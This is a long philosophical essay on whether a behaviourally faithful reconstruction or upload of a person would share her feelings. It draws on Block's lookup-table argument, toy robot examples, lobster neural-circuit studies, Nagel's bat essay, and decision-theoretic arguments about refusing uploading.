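Even a flawless imitation of Carol might have nothing like her mind behind it. The standard example is in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers list every conversation in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

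When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far and prints the next line from one of them. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks up replies that the programmers thought of in advance. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is copying each one's moves against the other.

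Block argues that programmers could in principle do the same for a robot with a full set of senses. A camera that records black and white dots can produce only finitely many pictures in a given time, and an intelligent creature could have eyes like that. A robot could therefore look up every movement and facial expression as well as every sentence. A table of everything Carol would ever do would be the most radical reconstruction, because it would reproduce all of her behaviour and almost none of her internal processes.

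His argument is about intelligence, not feeling. He thought other philosophers had already shown that behaviour doesn't guarantee pain, since a perfect actor could fake it. But the table is a stronger example than the actor, who at least has a mind. If the table printed "I miss my brother", it is hard to see what in the machine could be missing him.

But Block also imagines Martians who behave like people but whose psychology works quite differently, and he says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". In his view, the table lacks intelligence because its processing isn't rich enough, though he admits that he can't say exactly what that richness consists of. His argument therefore supports torekp's claim that the same behaviour can come without the same inner states, but not the claim that a radically different construction must bring radically different inner states.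 A reconstructed Carol might be like the table or like the Martians, and we couldn't tell which from her conversation.

Some people don't accept that the table is mindless. The roboticist Hans Moravec denied that it would be any less conscious than an ordinary program that could pass for human in conversation, according to hal (1999) in *Re: Implementation*, a message to an online discussion list. Few people find this believable, but anyone who thinks consciousness depends only on inputs and outputs has to agree with him.

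### Where the table came from

In the 2015 exchange, the commenter who objected to torekp's use of "uploading" had another reason for optimism. The commenter wrote that *GAZP vs. GLUT* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had shown that the only feasible way to imitate a particular brain perfectly is to perform computations that correspond in some way to the roles of its mental states. On this view, if functionalism is true, torekp's problem could never arise, because any perfect imitation of Carol that someone could actually build would feel what she felt.

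"GLUT" stands for giant lookup table. A table that stores the product of any two numbers from 1 to 100 needs 10,000 entries, which is manageable. Conversations are far worse. Suppose that people use only 850 different words and exchange 20 remarks of ten words each. That makes 200 words in all, so the number of possible conversations is

850^200 ≈ 7.6 × 10^585

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could store a table for even this short conversation. A feasible imitation must work out its replies instead of looking them up.

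*GAZP vs. GLUT* is mostly about how such a table could have come to exist. Someone might compute it from a description of a human brain by working out how the brain would respond to every possible input. The post points out that this would create an enormous number of conscious people, some of them in extreme pain. The table would then be like a mobile phone, which can talk about consciousness only because someone conscious is at the other end. If someone instead picked the right table out of a vast collection of random ones, whatever enabled them to pick it would probably be conscious. If the right table turned up by pure luck, Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't be conscious.

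His conclusion is therefore weaker than the one the commenter drew from it. He claims that when something talks about consciousness as people do, there is consciousness somewhere in the chain of causes behind the talk, but not necessarily in the thing talking. He considers a chatbot that remixes what people have written about consciousness, and locates the consciousness in the people who wrote the original text. A digital twin of Carol is similar. If it talks movingly about grief, its words can be traced to her interview and to millions of other writers, all of whom certainly had feelings. Carol wants to know whether the twin has feelings too, and the argument doesn't settle that.

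A commenter on the post thought the phone comparison proved too much, because if the consciousness belongs to whatever produced the table, then by the same reasoning an artificial mind's consciousness would belong to whatever produced that mind. The commenter also asked when a program with the right internal workings would stop being conscious if it were optimised one piece at a time. The post doesn't answer this, and someone who reconstructs a mind will probably end up with a program somewhere between the original program and the table.

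### When the match is only rough

The commenter's stronger claim may still be true, even though Yudkowsky didn't argue for it. An imitation of Carol that never failed, whatever happened to it, would need, for example, a state that stored the fact of her brother's death, made some songs unbearable and eased a little over the years, and that state would already do much of what grief does.

An imitation of Carol needs to match her only closely enough to reproduce her behaviour, which may not be close enough to preserve what she feels. Lukewarm water feels chilly to one of her hands and hot to the other, yet both hands fit the same rough description, a sensation plus a learned correction. A builder who matched only that description could give Carol the wrong sensation without making her any worse at judging temperature.

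Functionalists can reply that the roles of the two sensations differ in finer ways, since Carol calls one "chilly" and the other "hot". An imitation that matched all these finer roles might well feel what she felt. But to guarantee this, the commenter has to show that perfect behaviour requires such a fine match. The size of the lookup table doesn't show this, because it rules out only one absurd way of imitating Carol and leaves open all the programs that are small enough to build and work differently from her brain.

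When the imitation is imperfect, even the argument for a rough match is much weaker. A model can match someone's answers to 73% of survey questions without having states that work like theirs. A husband of forty years could probably fill in much of Carol's survey and predict which films would make her cry, without feeling what she feels. The existing twins do something similar with much less knowledge of the person. They may or may not have experiences of their own, but their success at imitation is very little evidence that they have Carol's.

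Better imitations would be stronger evidence, but surveys can measure improvement only up to a point. People repeat only about 80% of their own answers after two weeks, so a twin that agreed with Carol 80% of the time would do as well as she does herself, and any remaining difference would be hard to detect with this kind of survey. More revealing tests would put the imitation in situations where predictions based on its records would be wrong, as they were for the rats that suddenly craved salt. Researchers can check the imitation's responses against the person's while the person is alive, but if Carol has died and left only her letters, nobody can know how she would have reacted.

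## Referring to an experience by its construction and its behaviour together

Suppose Carol's reconstruction tells her family that it misses her brother. They may suspect that it feels something other than grief. If they are right, they have no word for that feeling. People learned "grief" from human cases, and on torekp's view the word refers to the process behind those cases. A person usually learns a word for a feeling by having the feeling, and nobody in the family can have this one.

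In *On desiring subjective states (post 3 of 3)*, torekp suggests that people could still talk about an experience, but would have to point at both the being's construction "under the hood" and the behaviour that goes with its felt states. We can call such a description a *joint specification*. Torekp gives the idea only half a sentence and doesn't explain why the construction or the behaviour alone wouldn't be enough, but an example with four imaginary robots can provide a reason.

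### Four robots and a bowl of soup

The robots run on soup. When a bell rings, each robot can go to the kitchen for soup or stay in a warm corner, which has a value of 2.

Robot A stores a value of 4 for the bell. Since 4 is more than 2, it goes to the kitchen. Robot B calculates the bell's value each time by multiplying its current need for fuel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the value of soup, which is 4. When B's tank is empty, its need is 1, so the bell is worth 4 and B goes to the kitchen too. Anyone who watched the robots only when their tanks were empty would think they worked the same way.

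When the tanks are three-quarters full, the robots' need falls to 0.25. The bell is now worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 to B, so B stays in the corner. It is still worth 4 to A, so A goes for soup even though it hardly needs any. B works rather like the rats that craved salt as soon as their bodies ran short of it, whereas A relies on a recorded value.

Robot B's fuel gauge gives 101 possible readings, from 0.00 to 1.00, and B goes to the kitchen whenever the reading is above 0.50. Robot C has a table that lists B's choice for each reading. C looks up the current reading and does what the table says, so it always does what B would do, and only an inspection can tell them apart. If an engineer opens B and lowers its stored value for soup from 4 to 1, B will never go to the kitchen again, because its product can't rise above 1. C has no value for soup, so the engineer would have to rewrite 50 rows of its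 table to change its behaviour in the same way.

Robot D has the same gauge as B and does the same multiplication, but its motors move it away from the option with the higher number. With an empty tank, D gets 4 for the bell and 2 for the corner, so it avoids the kitchen. With a nearly full tank, it gets 1 for the bell, so it leaves the corner and goes for soup.

| Robot | How it chooses | Bell's value and choice at need 1 | Bell's value and choice at need 0.25 |
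|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stored value | 4, kitchen | 4, kitchen |
| B | Need × value of soup, approaches the higher number | 4, kitchen | 1, corner |
| C | Table of B's choices | No value, kitchen | No value, corner |
| D | Need × value of soup, avoids the higher number | 4, corner | 1, kitchen |

If we identified B's state by its behaviour alone, we would include C, which never works out what soup is worth. Using only the multiplication would include D, which flees from soup when it most needs it. An engineer who saw only the multiplication also couldn't tell an appetite from something like fear, because an animal might multiply its present weakness (1) by the danger of a predator (4) and back away from whatever gives the larger product.

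### What the specification has to include

We could specify B's state by its construction and behaviour together as "the state in which the robot multiplies its present need for fuel by the value of soup, and in which a larger product draws it towards the soup". The construction part excludes A and C, and the behaviour part excludes D.

The specification also has to set a level of detail. Suppose robot E reaches the same product by adding logarithms. When need is 0.25, it adds −1.39 and 1.39, gets 0, and converts this back to 1. E fits the specification if "multiplies" covers any method of getting a product. If the specification also covers the steps, E is in a different state from B. At a minimum, a joint specification should include which quantities the system keeps track of, how it combines them and what the result does. Whether it should include more is a difficult question that the robot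 examples don't settle.

Mentioning a robot's behaviour helps show which of its many processes someone is talking about. A blueprint doesn't show this, even if it is complete enough for a careful reader to work out from D's motors and other parts that D runs away from soup. B, for example, may also have a clock and a battery heater, and mentioning its visits to the kitchen directs attention to the process behind them. A drawing of B's calculating parts alone would also leave out the fuel tank, and the reading on B's gauge counts as a *need for fuel* only because the gauge responds to that tank.

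The behaviour therefore serves the same purpose as the rough description that some causal theorists think a speaker needs when naming a sample. In a joint specification, the behaviour shows which process the speaker means, and inspecting that process shows what it is. On this reading, torekp's proposal is about how to pick out an experience and doesn't imply that the experience consists of a process plus some behaviour.

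Lewis's mixed theory also combines construction with causes and effects, but it is based on the effects a state usually has in a population. If D were one faulty robot from B's production line, its state would be the same desire as B's under Lewis's theory, but not under the joint specification above. People who think D might be longing for soup while its motors carry it away will prefer Lewis's answer.

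### Twenty million versions of a lobster's circuit

Philosophers can give their imagined robots any design, but there is also evidence that real nervous systems can produce the same output from different constructions. Some of the best evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. It produces a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm, which drives stomach muscles. Pacemaker neurons fire first and silence two other types, LP and PY. When the pacemakers stop, LP recovers and fires, and then PY does.

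Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to tune such a circuit. They built a computer model with one neuron of each type and seven synapses, and varied the settings. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in how easily electric current flowed through their membranes. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three could have any of six. The number of possible circuits was

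5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

They simulated all of them, which took several months. In about 4 million circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, and kept only the circuits that fell within the lobsters' normal range on all 15. A full cycle, for example, had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

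The circuits that passed varied widely and included all 150 possible combinations of model neurons. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with almost the same firing pattern, although every setting they compare differs at least threefold between the two. They also picked three circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. Even within these groups, most synapses ranged from absent to the greatest strength tested.

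Most combinations failed, though, and in almost all the successful circuits the synapse from LP to PY was weak. Its strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1% of them, although the simulations included strengths of up to 100. The same synapse is weak in real lobsters. So circuits with very different settings can work, but only if the settings balance one another.

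*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general explanation. A neural circuit has many more settings than its output has features, so many combinations of settings must lead to the same output. Similarly, a total of 10 could come from 1 and 9 or from 5 and 5. Beyond the simplified lobster model, Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many important settings vary two- to sixfold in real animals. Engineers trying to emulate brains have a related problem. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of brain activity are often not enough to determine a model's settings, even though they contain far more information than outward behaviour.

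These results support torekp's claim that behaviour doesn't reveal construction, but the circuits differ less radically than robots B and C do. All 20 million obey the same equations and follow much the same plan, so they are more like calculators with different gears than calculators with different algorithms. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation* comes closer to a difference in algorithm. Its experiments used pairs of neurons that inhibit each other and take turns firing. Pairs with similar settings but different mechanisms for switching turns responded differently to changes in temperature and chemical signalling.

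### What heat, acid and scissors reveal

Later work has shown that unusual conditions can expose differences invisible in ordinary ones. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, review experiments on the stomach neurons of crabs. As the temperature rises, the rhythm gets faster but the neurons still fire in the same order, until the rhythm breaks down at extreme temperatures. In one example, the rhythm was normal at 11 °C, collapsed at 31 °C and returned when the preparation cooled. Preparations from different crabs responded alike to moderate warming, but their rhythms broke down in different ways.

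Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, found the same pattern in isolated pacemakers, whose frequencies were similar at moderate temperatures but varied widely at high ones. Acidity has a comparable effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, found that the crabs' rhythms generally survived from pH 6.1 to pH 8.8, but that sensitivity to acidity varied greatly between animals.

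The point at which a rhythm fails can change during an animal's life. After the winter of 2011–2012, when the sea was 6 to 8 degrees warmer than normal, four preparations from local crabs kept their rhythm until about 36 °C. In crabs caught over the next two years, the rhythm went back to failing at lower temperatures. A failure under stress may therefore reflect the conditions an animal has been living in, as well as any lasting difference between it and other animals.

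Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility to a neural injury*, identified the particular difference that made one animal fail before another, which none of the crab experiments had done. They studied a sea slug called *Tritonia*, which swims away from danger by repeatedly bending its whole body. They cut a nerve that links two parts of the brain in 11 slugs and gave another 11 a sham operation. Beforehand, the groups did not differ significantly in how many times they bent. Afterwards, the number varied about three times as much among the slugs with the cut nerve. One of these could no longer swim, while another still managed five bends, against six for its partner in the sham group.

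In recordings from isolated brains, the strength of a single inhibitory synapse was related to how badly the cut disrupted the swimming pattern. Sakurai and colleagues then used a computer to inject current into the neuron as though this synapse were stronger or weaker. This made the damage from the cut correspondingly worse or milder, but didn't change the normal swimming pattern. The experiment is much like the engineer changing B's stored value for soup, except that the synapse's strength made no difference to the slug's behaviour until the slug was injured.

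*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 model lobster circuits with similar rhythms but different settings. Random changes to the settings disrupted some circuits more easily than others, but in every circuit, changing the neurons' own electrical properties did more harm than changing the synapses by the same proportion. If this also holds in human brains, a map of Carol's synapses, even with all their strengths, would lack the settings that most need to be right. The journal's reviewers said researchers should test the conclusion in other kinds of network.

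In all of these cases, a wider range of conditions reveals something about the construction, as a change of need did with robots A and B. A system like C, whose table covers every condition, still couldn't be detected from outside, but nobody has found one in nature. These experiments study rhythms, and few people think that a lobster's stomach neurons feel anything, so the experiments can't show whether two constructions with the same output would feel different.

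### Which differences count?

The lobster results also raise a problem for joint specification. If the specification includes the strength of every synapse and the electrical properties of every neuron, Carol's hunger and her brother's are different types of state, because two people are bound to differ in these details. The word "hunger" would then never have referred to anything they shared. Torekp doesn't want this result, since he or she says in the third post that words such as "pain" refer to processes in human beings generally. If the specification requires only that a state drive its owner to eat, it includes robot C. The right level of detail is somewhere in between, but torekp gives no rule for finding it.

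One possible rule is to ignore any difference no larger than those between healthy people. Hunger would then be a single type among humans, and an emulation with errors no larger than human variation would have it too. But the rule assumes that people's feelings are alike despite the differences between their brains, and some people may have a kind of hunger that others have never felt.

Under another rule, a difference counts only if it changes how the system responds to some disturbance. This separates A from B, and it separates B from C if the disturbances include an engineer changing the parts inside. Unfortunately, it also separates individual crabs from each other, since their rhythms fail differently in hot water, and with enough disturbances it would separate almost any two brains.

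A more promising rule is to count only the differences that the subject can notice. Torekp's term "subjectively identified aspect" suggests something like it, because the argument concerns states that people notice as such. Carol can tell the chilly sensation in her left hand from the hot one in her right, but she can't tell when a neuron replaces one of its ion channels. The specification would therefore include whatever makes the two sensations differ and leave out the ion channel replacement. But researchers would mostly have to rely on what a subject says it notices, and a machine like C could also have those reports in its table. To apply the rule, they would already have to know which internal processes count as noticing. Experts disagree about which biological details an emulation needs, and the details needed to reproduce feelings are even less certain.

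### Naming a feeling without knowing how it feels

Even with the right level of detail, a joint specification could let Carol's family identify which state they were talking about without knowing what it was like. Similarly, people can refer to "the letter in the sealed envelope" without having read it. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) thinks that people can use a bat's structure and behaviour to work out the general types of experience it has. Most bats find their way by listening for the echoes of their own shrieks. This sonar is a form of three-dimensional perception, and a bat probably also feels some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But each of these experiences also has a specific character that people can't conceive. Someone who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a *human being* to behave like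 a bat.

Nagel gives some support to torekp's claim that a different construction brings different feelings. He says that if he could look and behave like a bat without changing his fundamental structure, his experiences wouldn't be anything like a bat's. This is easy to believe because he would still have a human brain, and people know roughly what that is like. A reconstruction of Carol is a harder case because nobody knows what it is like to have its structure.

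In the preface to the anniversary edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) writes that the bat's mind contains more than a physiological or behavioural description could capture. A joint specification combines these two kinds of description, so on his view it would also leave something out. This doesn't stop it from referring to the bat's experience, because Nagel is also confident that the part people don't know about is real. He compares people thinking about bats to Martians thinking about people. The Martians might be unable to imagine human experience, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing precise to imagine.

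With a reconstruction or a robot, that confidence may be misplaced. Nagel takes it for granted that bats have experience because they are mammals, but he also says that robots could have all the functional states of people and experience nothing. "What robot B feels when it multiplies its need by the value of soup" may be like "the tallest building on the moon", a clear phrase that refers to nothing. The specification would still pick out a process in B, but it can't show that the process comes with a feeling. People need some other reason to believe that it does before they use the specification to talk about feelings.

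Nagel raises a further difficulty about statements that one thing *is* another. Suppose an engineer says that the reconstruction's sorrow is the activity in a certain circuit. One way to refer to the sorrow is through the circuit and the behaviour it causes. If the reconstruction is conscious, it can also refer to the sorrow by attending to the feeling. The engineer is claiming that both ways refer to the same thing. People have a fair idea of how water and H₂O could be the same thing. Nagel thinks they don't yet have such an idea for feelings and physical processes, though he doesn't conclude that the engineer is wrong.

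### Nagel's objective phenomenology

At the end of the 1974 essay, Nagel proposes a new way of describing experience, which he calls an *objective phenomenology*. People could understand its concepts without having had the experience themselves. The concepts might, for example, give a person blind from birth some idea of what it is like to see. Comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" don't help much, as anyone who has experienced both can tell. Nagel has more hope for describing the structure of perception, though he expects any such description to leave something out.

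Some philosophers have taken up the suggestion about structure. In *Objective Phenomenology*, Lee argues that facts purely about how experiences are structured are objective in this sense. One such fact seems to be that orange looks more like red than like green, which a blind person can understand. Lee adds that these facts don't remove the gap in our explanations of experience. A blind person could learn every similarity between colours and still wonder why seeing has that structure, or any felt character at all.

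Nagel hasn't given up on objective phenomenology. Responding to Ristau's discussion of animal minds, he objects to being presented as believing that people can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He says that discoveries about bats and other animals, including the zoologist Donald Griffin's, are just what he had in mind when he proposed the project. In *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism*, Tümkaya even interprets it as a route to a scientific account of consciousness, in which people would revise their everyday ideas about the mind.

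Carol's family would learn more about her feeling from an objective phenomenology than from a joint specification, which identifies it as "the feeling that this circuit produces when someone mentions her brother". A structural description might add that the feeling comes in waves, is closer to homesickness than to fear, and gets weaker when someone else is in the room. The family would then know a good deal about the feeling, though they still couldn't imagine it exactly.

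### Matching one person's similarities with another's

Researchers have already compared people's experiences of colour by matching their colours according to how similar each looks to the others, without assuming that one person's red corresponds to the other's. Suppose Carol rates how different three colours look to her, and gives red and orange a 2, orange and green a 6, and red and green a 7. A friend rates the same colours, but someone has replaced the names with letters. The friend gives Y and Z a 2, X and Y a 6, and X and Z a 7. Carol's most similar pair, red and orange, must be Y and Z, and her most different pair, red and green, must be X and Z. Z appears in both pairs, as red does, so Z is red, Y is orange and X is green.

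Genji Kawakita, Masafumi Oizumi and their colleagues collected people's ratings of how similar 93 colours looked, which make 4,278 pairs. They combined each group's ratings into a structure of distances between colours. A computer program then searched for the match between two groups' structures that best preserved these distances, without using the colours' labels. For groups with typical colour vision, the program largely matched each colour with the same colour in the other group. It couldn't match the structure from colour-blind participants with the one from people with typical vision.

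This is good evidence that colours have similar relations to one another for most people. It is weaker evidence that red looks the same to them, because two structures can match even if the experiences in them differ. The method also works only when a structure is lopsided enough. If delight, calm and misery lie evenly along a line, reversing the line leaves the distances between them the same, so we couldn't tell from the ratings if someone's delight and misery were swapped.

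Behaviour can help to settle such cases. Robots B and D both give the bell a value of 4 and the corner a value of 2 when their tanks are empty, so the distances between their values match perfectly. Only their movements show that the higher number attracts one and repels the other. Delight and misery also make people act differently, although critics of functionalism will say that this doesn't settle how delight and misery feel.

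Oizumi and other colleagues have since extended the method to emotion. They compared the emotions people reported while watching video clips with those AI models predicted for the same clips. The models did well at matching groups of clips that produce similar emotions, but less well with individual clips. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a model felt anything, because its task was to predict what people would report. Like robot C, it could give the right answers without the process that produces them in a person.

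A stricter comparison would look at internal states as well as ratings. In the invented example, Carol's sensations of −20 and +15 are 35 units apart, and an emulation of her would have two internal states with the same separation. The machine that gives her answers from a thermometer and a record of the earlier buckets would have no such pair. If researchers found a matching structure in both a system's reports and the processes behind them, they would have better grounds to think that its feelings were related to one another as Carol's are, but they would still need an independent reason to believe that it felt anything.

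## Whether it is reasonable to refuse the change

Suppose a company offers to replace Carol with a radical reconstruction while she is still healthy. The reconstruction would keep her promises and ring her brother's widow every Sunday, but nobody can tell her how its love and grief would feel. Carol may want to refuse. Torekp ended the first post with a simpler version of this problem, asking readers whether Gal's desire for a combustion engine was irrational and, if so, what her mistake was.

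### Can a preference be a mistake?

Most people who replied to *Gasoline Gal looks under the hood* saw no mistake in Gal's preference. Several held that preferences can't be irrational. Gal could be wrong about which car has a combustion engine, or even about what she wants, but she can't be wrong to want it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume took a similar view in the eighteenth century. If this view is right, Carol can refuse without giving a reason. But this is a weak defence, since it would equally protect someone who refused a life-saving operation because he disliked the surgeon's tie.

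One commenter objected that calling desires "just desires" ends a useful inquiry too early. If people can influence what they want and can also compare one desire with another, it may be a mistake to keep the worse one. Because of her taste, Gal spends some extra money and gets a little less acceleration, and she cares about both. Fuller suggests that she might come to love fuel cells if she worked with them. Gal admits that she might, but she isn't willing to wait and see.

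The two sides may disagree about where reasons come from. Heathwood sets out the main positions in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*. On the desire-based view, only a person's desires give her reasons to act. On the value-based view, reasons come from facts about what is good, never from desires. Hybrid views accept both sources. Carol can easily justify refusing on the desire-based view. On the value-based view, she has to claim that her way of loving is worth having and that the replacement might be worth less. The first claim is plausible, but her only support for the second is that nobody knows what the replacement would be worth.

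### Facts that nobody will detect

Fuller thinks Gal shouldn't care about a difference she can't detect in her own experience. A commenter answered with an example about marriage. Suppose Gal wants her husband to be faithful, but he has an affair that she never discovers and that does her no physical harm. By Fuller's reasoning, she should want only that he is faithful as far as she knows, but most people think she can reasonably want him to actually be faithful. Another commenter said that a partner's harmless and undetectable infidelity wouldn't matter. The first replied that the view that it does matter is so common that any theory of morality has to account for it or openly reject it.

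The example shows that people can care about something they will never detect without being confused. It helps Carol less than it might seem to, because an affair, unlike the design of an engine, breaks a promise. A closer comparison from the same discussion is a pair of identical watches, one of which was a present from the owner's grandfather. Most owners would mind if someone secretly swapped them, even if no promise was involved. A commenter called this preference essentialist, meaning that it assumes the watch has a hidden nature people can't perceive, but didn't look down on people who have it.

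Unlike the deceived wife, Carol knows about the change beforehand. She is more like a wife whose husband asks permission for an affair and offers her a pill to forget the conversation. She can reasonably refuse because of what she cares about now, even if she would never be upset later.

### The experience machine and the desire machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that people care about more than their experiences. In 1974 he imagined an *experience machine* that could give its users any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel. Most people think plugging in wouldn't be good for them, even though they would enjoy it and never know they were in a machine.

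This supports Gal against Fuller, but Carol's case is nearly the reverse of Nozick's. His machine provides the feelings and takes away the real friends and achievements. The reconstruction would keep calling a real widow, and only the feelings would change. Someone who refuses the experience machine because real relationships matter more to her than how life feels therefore has some reason to accept the reconstruction.

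*The Desire Machine* describes another imaginary device, which alters its users' desires so that they want everything that actually happens. They are never frustrated, but they sink into lethargy because they don't want to change anything. This is a problem for *desire satisfactionism*, the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On that view, people should be eager to enter the machine, but hardly anyone thinks they should.

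The paper uses the machine to ask how people should judge changes in their own desires. If they judge by the desires they have beforehand, nearly every change looks like a mistake. A child who stops wanting to be an astronaut is less likely to become one, so by this standard she should have kept wanting it. If they judge by the desires they have afterwards, the best change is the one that makes them easiest to satisfy, which supports using the desire machine. Requiring new desires to fit coherently with old ones doesn't help much, because few adults' desires are a coherent extension of those they had at five.

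The paper's solution is that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when the desire is more *fitting*, meaning that its object is more worth wanting. A person's well-being is then the sum of the fittingness of all her satisfied desires. Suppose Carol has ten desires, each with a fittingness of 0.9, and six are satisfied. Her well-being is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. If the desire machine gives her ten satisfied desires, each with a fittingness of 0.4, her well-being falls to 10 × 0.4 = 4.

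This is a good reason to refuse an upload that would want the wrong things, but a poor reason to refuse one that would want the same things with a different feeling. Whether the widow's happiness is worth wanting doesn't depend on how it feels to want it. Carol could reply that a desire with an unfamiliar feeling is a different desire, but she would still have to show that the new desire was less fitting.

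### Keeping what already exists

In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended refusing to replace a valuable thing with a slightly more valuable one. He argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist. A museum director who destroyed a good painting whenever a slightly better one was available to replace it would seem not to value paintings properly. Cohen also recognised that a thing can matter to someone because of its place in her life, as a grandfather's watch does. He accepted that a large enough improvement can justify losing something valuable.

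Carol could say the same about her love and grief, without claiming that human feelings are better than whatever the reconstruction would have. But Cohen's argument is about particular things, so it fits the watch better than the engine. Gal loves a kind of engine, and is happy to buy a different car the next day. Feelings don't fit the argument easily either. A pang of grief is over in minutes, so refusing the upload can't preserve it, but Carol could preserve her lifelong capacity to feel grief in her own way.

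Cohen's argument may also support a stronger conclusion than torekp wants. If the particular thing is what matters, even a faithful emulation is a replacement if it destroys Carol's brain, just as an exact copy of the watch would be.

### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, argues that uploading is too risky for a rational person. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar 2011) argues against Kurzweil, an inventor who expects people to become enormously more intelligent by uploading. If Searle is right that computers only manipulate symbols and can't think, an upload is an unconscious machine and the person is dead. Agar models his argument on Pascal's wager, which says that people should try to believe in God because they have so much to gain if God exists.

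| | If Kurzweil is right | If Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| Upload | You live, with far greater enhancements | You die, and an unconscious machine replaces you |

Agar says uploading is irrational even for someone who is 80% sure that Kurzweil is right. He thinks doctors will probably be able to extend healthy life indefinitely before anyone can upload a mind, so people who gamble on uploading will have a great deal to lose. If uploading comes first, he allows that it could be rational for someone who is terminally ill.

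Agar also thinks the prize is less attractive than it looks. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million both have an expected value of $100,000. Most people would prefer the first, because a hundred times as much money wouldn't do them a hundred times as much good. Similarly, modest enhancements would give people much of what they want, such as long life, good health and fluent French.

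The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that too many actions carry some chance of death for anyone to avoid them all. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a blog post about the debate, explains that Agar conceded this but argued that the risk from uploading is high enough to matter. Intelligent people who know all the arguments still agree with Searle, and their opponents should take seriously the possibility that Searle is right. Agar imagines an omniscient being who offers people a bet on their philosophical views, with a small cash prize if they are right and death if they are wrong. He is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. The blog post objects that this only restates the wager in a more general form.

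The size of the risk can't settle the question without the size of the reward. Let *B* be the value of the life that someone keeps by refusing, *U* the value of life as a successful upload, and *p* the probability that uploading kills her. Uploading has the higher expected value if

(1 − *p*) × *U* > *B*

If *p* is 0.2 and *B* is 100, *U* has to be more than 125. Agar's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that uploading wouldn't be much better than a long and healthy human life. That claim is plausible for people who mainly want more of the life they have, but not for someone who longs to do things that only an upload could do. For a dying patient whose remaining life has a value of 1, *U* only has to be more than 1.25.

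Agar's table leaves out the outcome that worries torekp, in which the upload is conscious but has different feelings from the original person. Suppose Carol values her present life at 100. She thinks there is a 20% chance that her upload would feel nothing, which she values at 0, and a 50% chance that it would feel as she does, which she values at 150 because it would live longer. She gives the remaining 30% to unfamiliar feelings. Her decision depends on how much she values those feelings, which she has never had. If she values them at 60, the expected value of uploading is 0.5 × 150 + 0.3 × 60 = 93, and she should keep her present life. If she values them at 100, the expected value is 105, and she should upload.

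### Feelings she can't assess in advance

The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't work out such a value in the usual way. *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, asks readers to imagine that they have one chance to become a vampire. Their friends have all done it and love it, but say that a mere human can't understand what it is like. People normally make big decisions by imagining how each option would feel, but here they can't imagine how being a vampire would feel.

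According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, transformative experiences change people in two ways. They teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and they alter core preferences and goals. Tasting durian, a pungent Asian fruit, does only the first. Someone who has never tried it can't decide by taste whether to have durian or pineapple for breakfast, but little depends on the choice. Much more is at stake when a man who has been deaf since birth considers a cochlear implant, which would let him hear. He doesn't know what hearing is like, and it could change his whole way of life.

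In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) replies that people can choose rationally without knowing what an experience is like, as long as they have reasonable estimates of how likely they are to enjoy it. Suppose pineapple is worth 7 to someone, and she thinks durian has a 60% chance of being worth 9 and a 40% chance of being worth −9. The expected value of durian is 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 9 = 1.8, which is less than 7, so she should choose the pineapple even though she has no idea what durian tastes like.

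Bykvist's reply works well for durian, because plenty of people have eaten it and said what they thought, but less well for Carol. Nobody has lived as a reconstruction, so she has little basis for her probabilities. Bykvist accepts that there might be a genuine problem if someone can't make even a rough estimate. He thinks the more serious difficulty with transformative choices is that they can change people's deepest values.

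Paul's argument doesn't favour refusal, however, because if Carol can't assess the new feelings, she can't say that she would dislike them. She can still refuse for reasons that don't require her to imagine them. Agar observes that most parents would find the prospect of ceasing to care about their children as chilling as that of being unable to protect them. They can feel this way without knowing what indifference would be like. But a reconstruction that behaved as Carol does would look after her children, so this reason is strongest if the change might also affect her behaviour.

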